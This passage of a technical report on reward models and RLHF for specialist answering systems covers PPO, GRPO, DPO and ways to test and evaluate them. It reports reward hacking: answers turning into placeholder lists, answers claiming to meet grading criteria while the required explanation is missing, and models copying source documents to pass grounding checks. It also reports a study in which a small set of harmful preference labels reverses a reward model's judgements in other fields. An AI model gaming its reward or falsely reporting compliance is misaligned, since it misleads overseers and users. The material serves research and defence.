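Both document studies used language models to label the pairs. Coman and colleagues did not check their labels against human judgement. Franzone and colleagues compared four model judges, and relabelling with the other judges left 91.7% of the preferences unchanged. However, judges that agree can still be wrong about the law.

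On RAG-RewardBench, another test of document-based answers, the best RAGferee model scored 61.5% and the general Skywork model 74.1% when both had the documents. Coman and colleagues blame the benchmark, which they think mostly rewards general quality. They point out that without the documents, the RAGferee model improved to 67.9%, while the general model fell only to 70.0%. Since the two models were then only about two points apart, the narrow training can't have done much damage to the RAGferee model's general judgement. However, a more recent experiment shows that narrow training can cause such damage.

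### How a thousand bad labels spread

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two Skywork reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance. Each pair had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, and the harmful one was labelled as better. In one pair, the parent of a two-year-old describes the child's first seizure, during a fever. The sound answer says that a doctor should see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to go to the emergency department. The sound and harmful answers were about equally long and equally hedged, so the reward models couldn't learn the labels from length or hedging.

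The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, careers and home safety. As a control, they trained another copy on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The table shows the results for the Llama-based model, where the lead is the sound answer's score minus the harmful answer's.

| Training | Harmful answer scored higher | Average lead of the sound answer | RewardBench 2 |
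|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.1 | 83.8% |
| Harmful medical advice labelled better | 87.6% | −2.6 | 78.5% |
| Harmful financial advice labelled better | 97.6% | −3.6 | 79.0% |
| Politer medical answer labelled better | 9.5% | 3.0 | – |

After training only on medical pairs, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 97% of the legal pairs. But its score on RewardBench 2, a widely used general test, fell by only about five points and was still higher than that of the other Skywork model, which had no further training. A developer who relied on that test would have seen only a slightly worse reward model and might well have released it. The score on the test's safety section fell by 11 points, which is a stronger warning but still far too small a drop to suggest that the model's preferences had reversed.

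The harmless control is more relevant to ordinary projects, because nobody sets out to reward harmful advice. Training the model to prefer politeness cut the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones from 37 to 3. Most of this drop is a change of scale, which would not by itself change the order of the answers. But the spread of the leads shrank less than their average, which fell from 2.8 to 1.3 standard deviations, so more leads fell below zero. After training, the model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of all pairs and 22% of medical pairs. These figures rose to 19.4% and 40% when the researchers updated the whole network instead of a small set of added weights.

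Politeness may not be the only cause, because the politer answers were also longer, more hedged and tended to leave out specific explanations. The model therefore learned several habits at once from the control. The same can easily happen with a real dataset, for example if pharmacists often choose the warmer of two correct answers.

The experiment has limits. Every label in the harmful sets was wrong, and Puri and Prakash did not test sets with only 5% or 20% wrong labels or train an answering model against the damaged reward models. Language models wrote all the pairs, and both reward models came from the same developer. On open-ended questions unrelated to advice, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer much less often, in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training.

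A simple slip, such as a script that swaps the columns for preferred and rejected answers, can reverse a whole set of labels. Reading twenty random pairs just before training, in the exact form the training program receives, would catch this. Subtler errors take more reading. If 2% of the labels favour a dangerous answer, an expert who checks 150 random pairs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

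The leads also give an early warning. After 10 of the 63 updates in the harmful medical training, the average lead had already fallen from 37 to about 8, but the model still ranked 92% of the pairs correctly, so a developer who logged only accuracy would have noticed little. The size of the leads also matters in the next stage, because the KL penalty is weighed against the reward. If the leads shrink twelvefold and the developer leaves λ unchanged, the penalty will count about twelve times as much relative to the reward.

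### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

A common use of a reward model is *best-of-N*, in which the answering model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. To return the best answer, the reward model must score it above all the others. If a reward model is right about 83.7% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, it will rank the best answer above four others only 49% of the time (0.837⁴).

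Real mistakes are not independent, so the drop is usually smaller, but it is still large. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking therapy, using 118 cases of six sessions each. Some cases came from real therapy or textbooks, and others from a synthetic dataset. The counsellor's original reply counted as the best answer. Language models were told to write worse replies with a subtle fault that therapy clients have complained about, such as judging the client or not listening. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and agreed with the label in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

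| Reward model | Correct on pairs | Picked the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, prompted | 78.0% | 73.4% |

DeepSeek had the lowest pair accuracy of the three but picked the best answer most often, so choosing a model by pair accuracy would have been a mistake for this use. It may have had an advantage because a prompted judge can read all the candidate answers together. The test has a common weakness. The better answer always came from a counsellor and the worse ones from a language model, so a reward model could learn to recognise the difference in style. Zhou and colleagues also found that retrieving material about the therapy raised the pair accuracy of all three prompted judges they tried by two to four points, while adding worked examples to the prompt made all three worse.

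Pair accuracy can also hide a reward model's failure to account for the user's request. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to the same task in different styles, then write a request that suited each one. For a question about armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. All four answers are acceptable in general, so the reward model has to change its ranking with the request. Among 24 models and prompting methods, the highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on the four-way choice, where guessing would give 25%.

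The researchers also worded each request in three ways. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings 57.95% of the time. A much larger prompted model, Qwen3-235B, was about equally accurate but gave identical rankings only 16.34% of the time. The requests and answers are all synthetic and concern style, not medical or legal substance. But a specialist system must serve both nurses and patients, so its reward model should rank answers the same way whether a question says "anticoagulant" or "blood thinner".

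Pair tests still have some use. Huang and colleagues had ten reward models each choose from four answers to 100 legal questions, and ranking the models by the resulting scores gave almost the same order as their benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.98). However, choosing with the best reward model raised the average score only from 51.0 to 54.3, and choosing with the worst left it slightly below what a single answer would have scored. In counselling the rank correlation was 0.70, and the researchers measured quality only by similarity to a reference reply.

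### A test plan

The developer should collect the test data before any training, using questions that are not in the training set. About 300 pairs with expert labels are a reasonable start. If a reward model gets 80% of them right, its true accuracy is probably between 75% and 84%. The developer should test every option on the same pairs, starting with those that need no training: a general reward model, a prompted judge, and the same judge with reference answers or documents. Fine-tuning is worth the expense only if it clearly beats these. If two models disagree on 60 of the 300 pairs, and one is right on 35 of those and the other on 25, their accuracy differs by about three points, which could easily be luck.

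| Test | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the field | Score the 300 pairs, and report each topic and all pairs with a dangerous answer separately | Errors cluster in one topic, or a dangerous answer wins |
| Simple rules | Calculate how often the longer answer is the preferred one | The reward model barely beats this rule |
| Picking the best | For 100 questions, have experts read the top-scoring of eight answers and a random one of the eight, without knowing which is which | The chosen answers are no better than the random ones |
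| Missing evidence | Remove the passage that holds the answer | A confident answer still beats an honest refusal |
| Rewording | Ask 100 questions in three ways each | The top answer changes with the wording |
| Stated audience | Ask the same question as a nurse and as a patient | The same answer wins both times |
| Other fields | Score sound and harmful answers from several unrelated fields before and after fine-tuning | A pair that was right before is now wrong |
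| Score scale | Record the average lead and its spread during training | The lead falls sharply while accuracy holds steady |

The test of how well the reward model picks the best answer should use the answering model's own answers. Experts read only 200 of them, which is much less work than ranking all 800. If none of the 100 chosen answers is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3%, so a field where errors can kill needs a test with more questions.

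The pairs from other fields work like the regression tests that programmers run after changing software. They don't need specialist labels, since most people can see that a child's first seizure needs medical attention, and the developer can reuse them for every new version. Counting the pairs that the old version ranked correctly and the new one gets wrong is more informative than comparing totals, because gains in one field can hide losses in another.

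A developer who keeps choosing between versions by their results on the same 300 pairs will gradually select for luck on those pairs. It is worth setting aside about 100 more, labeled by experts who did not rank any of the training data, and using them only once, to test the version the team intends to use.

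## Training the answering model against the reward model

A reward model that has passed its tests can be used to train the answering model. This creates a new risk, because training pushes the answering model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of those scores will be wrong.

### The objective and its solution

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the answering model responds to question $x$ with answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the reference model's probability for the same answer. Training tries to maximise

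$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over the questions. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The strength of the penalty, λ, often appears as β or τ in technical papers.

The best possible $\pi$ has an exact formula. Putting both terms under one sum gives

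$$J(\pi) = -\lambda \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}$$

The products in the denominator don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals $\lambda \ln Z(x)$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best answering model is $\pi^*$.

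Suppose the reference model tells the patient on warfarin to see a doctor 90% of the time and explains the bleeding risk 10% of the time, and the explanation scores 2 higher. The solution depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Probability of the explanation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

If the reference model never produced answers that explain the risk, their probability would stay at 0 for any λ. The model would first have to learn to produce them through supervised fine-tuning.

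λ also determines what happens to a minority view. Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. At a λ of 1, the trained model writes the first answer 60% of the time, but at 0.1 it does so 98% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi call the extreme case, with no penalty at all, preference collapse, because the model then always gives the top-scoring answer.

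### Proximal policy optimisation

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ directly, since that would mean scoring every possible answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approaches the solution in small steps:

1. The answering model writes answers to a batch of questions.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts $\lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the answering model has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, and λ is 0.1, the deduction is 0.30.
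3. Another network, the *value model*, predicts the reward from the question and the text so far. The *advantage* measures how much better the result was than predicted.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A token gains nothing more once its probability has moved by a set proportion, commonly 20%, in the favoured direction.
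5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The limit in step 4 keeps each update small, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model. Liu and colleagues describe PPO as resource-intensive because it must keep generating new answers and needs a value model. The usual setup runs four models: answering, reference, reward and value.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

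DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024, which does without the value model. The answering model writes a group of answers to each question, and the advantage of each answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

The update then works much as in PPO, usually with the KL penalty as a separate term. *ATTRICITE* (2026), which trains a small model to find the paper that a citation refers to, uses groups of eight.

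The four warfarin answers that scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 would get advantages of 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Subtracting the mean suits a reward model trained on preferences because it removes the arbitrary constant in its scores, which can differ from question to question.

However, the advantages are only relative, so if all four answers are dangerous, the least dangerous still gets a positive advantage and training makes it more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Scores of 1.020, 1.010, 1.005 and 0.995 would produce exactly the same four advantages, so noise in the reward model's scores for four nearly identical answers can affect training as much as a real difference between a safe answer and a harmful one.

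### Best-of-N

Best-of-N leaves the answering model unchanged, but it still shifts the distribution of the answers that users receive. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the reference model is

$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of $N$ falls at position $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$. The formula is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen answers. Its value is about 0.64 for 4 answers, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

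Best-of-N is a good first experiment because it needs no training run, and a developer can vary $N$ to see whether more selection helps. The drawback is that a deployed system with $N$ = 16 has to write 16 answers to every user's question.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given answering model would be optimal:

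$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting that difference into the usual loss, for a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, gives

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\lambda \ln \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

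A developer can minimise this directly on the experts' preference pairs, without a separate reward model, value model or new answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) still has the problems of learning from preference pairs. It assumes a single score per answer, ranks answers by Borda count when raters disagree, and can learn to favour longer or more confidently worded answers.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so training can make both answers less likely as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater has seen. Raheja and Pochhi add that the KL limit holds only at the ideal solution and doesn't restrain the model before training reaches it. They also cite a proof that methods like DPO need preference data covering every kind of answer the model might give, while methods that generate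 new answers need much less coverage. A few thousand expert pairs are unlikely to cover that range.

One remedy is *online DPO*, in which the current answering model keeps writing new pairs of answers and a judge labels them. This again requires a reward model or something similar.

### Why more training can make answers worse

A reward model's score combines an answer's quality with error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. This kind of error slows improvement in quality but doesn't reverse it.

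When training reaches answers unlike those the raters compared, the reward model's score can keep rising while quality stalls or declines. This is called over-optimisation. For example, if raters usually preferred longer answers among those of up to 400 words, the reward model may still reward extra length at 1,500 words.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, the researchers trained smaller reward models on them, and they then measured true quality with the large model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in true quality fitted these curves:

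$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the curve later bends down. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 for best-of-N, quality would peak at a $d$ of 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 or about 147 answers per question. At a $d$ of 4, quality would be back where it started. The researchers fitted the best-of-N curve on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

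Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance, and repeating the same data four times didn't help. This threshold matters less when a developer starts from a good general reward model, since RAGferee's gains came from as few as 1,000 pairs.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty had an effect like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to the reference model but did not improve quality at a given distance, although they warn that this could depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL value for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

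### How far the 2022 curves still hold

The rise and fall still appears with newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with online DPO and rated the results with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge. With one trained reward model that reasoned before choosing, the story-writing model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460.

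More surprisingly, in the paper's comparison of reward models, those that reasoned before judging were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but those that judged immediately produced the better answering model in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. These results support trying the leading reward models in short training runs before choosing one.

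The decline also appears when quality is measured with an answer key instead of another model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as $N$ grows. Its method avoids the fall by lowering the scores of unusual answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 study had left unclear. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

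$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's dependence on data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it fitted well. By this rule, doubling the comparisons justifies adding only about 0.69 to the KL budget. The rule doesn't set the starting level, which depends on how well the reward model generalises from comparisons about one question to other questions. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training an answering model.

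Optimizing against a flawed reward model doesn't always reduce answer quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-N can't do harm. Other errors can make quality drop from the start. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee protection. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites a result by Kwa and colleagues that the penalty fails when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, because the answering model can then raise its average reward by writing a few wildly overrated answers, with very little increase in KL divergence.

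### What it looks like in specialist answers

The most direct medical evidence comes from training on rubric scores, which are also an imperfect stand-in for quality. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and graded its answers to hard HealthBench questions with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Hiding a random half of the rubric criteria at each step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

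Growing answer length is the easiest sign of over-optimisation to spot. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers contained more factual claims as training went on, including more incorrect ones. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which covers open medical questions, versions that gave all-or-nothing credit for each criterion earned higher training rewards than a version with three levels of credit, but averaged 49.26 on medical tests, compared with 51.51 for the three-level version. The full version of the method also produced the shortest answers. Correcting for length may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction in DPO did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

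The answering model can also add claims about the quality of its answer. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers increasingly included statements that they met the grading criteria, although the required explanation was missing, and that a judge could still give them high scores. A medical answer might similarly include the phrase "a complete safety review" but omit the bleeding risk.

Evidence on needless hedging is thinner. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters punish admitted doubt and so teach models to sound certain, but it offers no measurements. InstructGPT hedged at length about a cannonball and a pumpkin, which suggests the opposite effect. Whether training increases or reduces hedging probably depends on what the raters rewarded. A developer can count disclaimers in answers to settled questions, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and see whether the number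 grows during training.

A reward model without access to the cited passage can only reward the presence of a citation, so training does not favour passages that support the claim. Checking each sentence against the documents helps, but *Copying Is Not Grounding* shows that models then exploit the check by copying the documents, and that common defences change the form of the problem without solving it. For example, a patient who asks about ibuprofen could receive three accurate paragraphs copied from a drug label and still not know what to take.

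### Rewards for answers that rest on documents

The reward model needs the documents that the answering model retrieved, but extra material can distort its scores. If it is also given a reference answer with facts missing from those documents, it may score a lucky guess above an honest statement that the documents don't settle the question. To discourage the answering model from copying passages, a developer can keep a preference score for usefulness alongside the check that the documents support the answer, and track what share of each answer is copied word for word.

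Declining to answer needs a reward of its own. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of $c$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains by answering only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The method worked on medical questions as well as logic and mathematics, but it requires answers that a program can check. Simply stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect on leading models.

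Declining also does harm when the patient needs help tonight. If declining scores $-a$ instead of 0, the confidence threshold for answering becomes $(c-a)/(1+c)$, so with $c$ = 9 and $a$ = 1 the model should answer when it is at least 80% sure. For open questions, experts can rank a specific refusal, which says what is missing and whom to ask, above both a guess and a bare referral.

An answer that fails a factual check should get a low reward whatever its preference score, which is safer than adding the check as one more score. With GRPO, that reward shouldn't be too low. Suppose the fourth warfarin answer fails and gets −10. The advantages of the other three become 0.75, 0.54 and 0.44, so training barely distinguishes the best from the worst of them. Setting the failing reward one point below the lowest passing score in the group avoids this. If every answer fails, all should get the same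 reward, so that every advantage is 0 and training doesn't reinforce the least bad answer.

If users will read the reasoning, the check should cover it too. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that GRPO with a reward only for the final answer increased unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers. The reward can also include penalties for known forms of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) used such penalties in medical question answering to reduce two of these: giving the answer without the reasoning and ignoring the required format. Accuracy remained good.

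### Loss of general ability

Training a model on one field can weaken it elsewhere, and tests in that field may not show this. *ConRub-Med* tested two versions of its training, one of which also compared answers in pairs when their rewards tied. The two versions had similar averages on medical tests (51.51 and 51.76) but not on a separate set of general tests (62.96 and 74.27).

A developer should therefore run the same general tests before training and regularly during it. For a hospital system, these might cover arithmetic, following instructions, summarising a long document, the other languages patients use, and refusing harmful requests. On a test of 500 questions, a fall of one or two points could be chance, so the developer should also look at which questions the model used to get right and now gets wrong. If ability falls, the developer can raise λ, stop earlier or mix general material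 into the training. Ouyang and colleagues reduced such losses in InstructGPT by also training on some ordinary text during reinforcement learning.

### What to monitor and when to stop

A learned reward can't show when to stop training, because answer quality may peak long before the reward levels off, as it did in the medical run at step 240. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, found that reward curves in GRPO level off predictably, and suggest stopping there to save computing. That is sensible if the reward comes from an answer key.

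The *Rubric Dropout* project checked its model every 20 steps, a reasonable pattern to copy. Yang and colleagues tracked the training reward, the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges, and the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger one rejected. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so it graded only samples from these checks. The stronger judge should come from a different model family and play no part in training. A constant gap between the judges may only mean that one is stricter, but if the stronger judge's score falls while the training reward rises, that is a reason to stop training.

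A specialist system needs a few more measurements at each check:

- the KL divergence and the average length of answers
- the share of answers that decline, separately for questions with and without an answer in the documents
- the share of cited passages that support the claim, and the share of text copied from them
- the share of GRPO groups in which every answer gets the same reward, since these teach the model nothing
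- the general tests

Someone should also read about twenty answers each time, because a new trick won't appear in any measurement designed for old ones.

A simple rule is to save the model at every check, stop when the stronger judge's score has fallen twice in a row, and go back to the version with the highest score. A serious safety failure or a clear loss of general ability should stop the run immediately. The highest score will be partly luck, so experts should compare the chosen version with the model from before this stage on new questions, without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

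If quality peaks early, the remedy is usually to improve the reward model rather than train for more steps. The developer can have experts rank the latest answers, including those the two judges scored most differently, and retrain the reward model on both the old and new rankings. The developer can also train several reward models and use their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes. This helps only where the models make different mistakes.

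Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, and retraining the reward model for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final quality. Two rounds would add $0.69\beta d$ and four rounds $1.39\beta d$, if each new reward model is as good as the first. A team that can afford 3,000 expert comparisons may therefore do better to save a third of them for answers the model writes after its first round of training.

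## Judging whether the trained system answers better

After training, the developer has to find out whether RLHF produced better answers than a simpler system would have. Comparing the finished system with the starting model doesn't show this, because the finished system usually also has retrieval, supervised fine-tuning and several sampled answers to choose from, and any of these could explain the improvement.

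Retrieval alone can improve answers substantially. In *Reward-RAG*, Nguyen, Chin and Tai (2024) used a reward model to train the search step but not the answering model. With the documents this search found, GPT-4 answered 50.9% of one set of factual questions exactly right, compared with 40.3% without documents.

### Comparisons that separate the parts

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
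| Starting model with and without documents | Retrieval |
| Fine-tuned model against starting model | Example answers |
| Best of N from the fine-tuned model against one answer from it | The reward model as a way of choosing answers |
| Model after reinforcement learning against fine-tuned model, one answer each | Reinforcement learning with the whole reward |
| Model after reinforcement learning against best of N from the fine-tuned model | Whether training beats choosing |
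| The same reinforcement learning with and without the preference reward | The preference reward itself |

All the versions should start from the same base model and, except in the first row, receive the same documents. The gain from a reward can also depend on whether the model was fine-tuned first. *FaithMed* (2026) tested a reward for each step of medical reasoning with and without fine-tuning. On its smaller model, the reward added 9.2 percentage points to accuracy without fine-tuning and 6.1 after it. A developer who tested the reward only without fine-tuning would have overestimated what it adds to a normal pipeline, which includes fine-tuning.

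The experts who judge the answers should not be the ones who supplied the training labels. The reward model has learned the labelers' tastes, so they may like the trained model's answers more than their colleagues would. Evaluators should also split the results by criterion, type of question and specialty. CLR-voyance, for example, beat GPT-5 easily among spine surgeons but not among family physicians.

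*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) reports a small but careful test of this kind. Two researchers who specialise in clinical text compared 50 pairs of hospital summaries, one from the base model and one from the same model after DPO. They saw the evidence behind the summaries but not which model had written each one, and the second researcher saw every pair in the opposite order from the first. Factual faithfulness was chosen in advance as the main outcome, and margins of error were calculated by patient because the 50 pairs came from only 20 patients.

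### WebGPT

Two early projects made most of these comparisons for answers that cite sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, with instructions to look for relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references. The reward model started from the fine-tuned model and learned from about 16,000 of the comparisons, with each tie counted as half a win. The largest models, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

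| Answer | Compared with | Raters' preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned model | 58% |
| Best of 64 | Fine-tuned model | 68% |
| Best of 64 | People using the same browser | 56% |
| Best of 64 | Top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |

Best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning, and combining the two added little. The comparison is uneven because best-of-64 runs the whole search 64 times for each question and can visit many more pages. Nakano and colleagues also point out that the reward model was trained mainly on answers from the fine-tuned model and from best-of-N, so its scores may have been less reliable for answers from the reinforcement learning model.

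A careless baseline would also have made RLHF look more useful than it was. When the researchers carefully chose how long to fine-tune and how randomly to sample, they closed much of the gap they had first seen between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

For the comparison with Reddit, Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors, gave them only brief instructions and removed the citations, which would have identified the model's answers. The answers still differed in writing style, and the contractors had more trouble checking facts without references. The comparison with people using the browser avoided both problems, but it followed the same procedure as the training comparisons and so measured success by the criteria that the reward model had learned.

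### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters. It sends the question to Google Search, reads the results, and writes an answer with a word-for-word quotation as evidence.

The raters were paid contractors whose preferences had matched the researchers' on at least 85% of a set of test items. They marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose between two answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. It also learned to predict whether an answer was both plausible and supported, which is the measure in this table:

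| Version | Short factual questions (115) | Requests for explanations (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of N | 74.8% (N = 64) | 66.9% (N = 16) |

Reference answers and evidence from human annotators scored 83.5% on the short questions.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of good answers by about 10 percentage points on each question set, while choosing the best of 64 answers raised it by 20 to 30. The 10-point gain on either set alone could be chance. Over all 236 questions, reinforcement learning raised the share from 43.2% to 53.4%, with a margin of error of about nine points on the gain. The gain from choosing the best of 64 answers is much too large to be chance.

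When the system could choose among many answers, reinforcement learning helped with explanations but not with short questions. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, which left less to choose from, and that the training had used mostly requests for explanations. The difference on the short questions is only six answers, so it may be due to chance.

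The highest figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers reported results for the values of N that had worked best on these kinds of question. Raters could also skip questions, and only 115 of the 307 short questions had ratings for every version. The skipped questions may have been harder to judge.

The reward model was also useful for deciding when not to answer. If its score for the best answer fell below a fixed threshold, the system replied "I don't know". When it attempted 70% of the questions, over 90% of its short answers and over 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. The approximate effect on 100 questions of each kind is:

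| | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, answering all | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Short questions, declining 30% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, answering all | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanations, declining 30% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On short questions, the system withheld about 17 good answers to avoid giving 13 bad ones. That would not be worthwhile for trivia but probably would be for questions about drug interactions. It is surprising that a single score threshold worked, since scores from a reward model trained only on comparisons have no fixed meaning across questions. It may have worked here because the reward model was also trained on raters' judgments of individual answers.

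### Supported by a quotation but false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, the system answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and supported this false answer with a genuine quotation from a page about the company's slogan.

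A system that must quote a source may find no evidence for a true answer. For example, there may be no page stating that Red Bull does not give people wings. A source can also be wrong, out of date or fictional. Even a good source can mislead if the quotation leaves out an exception. A leaflet might say that ibuprofen suits most adults with back pain, then exclude people on warfarin in the next sentence. GopherCite's reward model received only the quotation, so it could not have detected such an omission.

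Training a system on raters' approval can make it choose worse references. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards references that raters find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. When experts judge whether an answer is true, they should therefore consider evidence beyond what it quotes.

### RAG-Reward and the independence of the judge

Later projects often replace the raters with a language model. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini label 35,000 pairs of document-based answers, descriptions and summaries. The model compared each pair for made-up content, completeness, wordiness and, for answers to questions, citation of sources. A reward model trained on these labels agreed with o3-mini on 84.3% of new pairs.

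The researchers then had two small models write 16 answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned each model on the answers that the reward model scored highest. When o3-mini compared answers from the trained and original models, it chose the trained Mistral model's answers 68.4% of the time and the trained Llama model's 65.6%.

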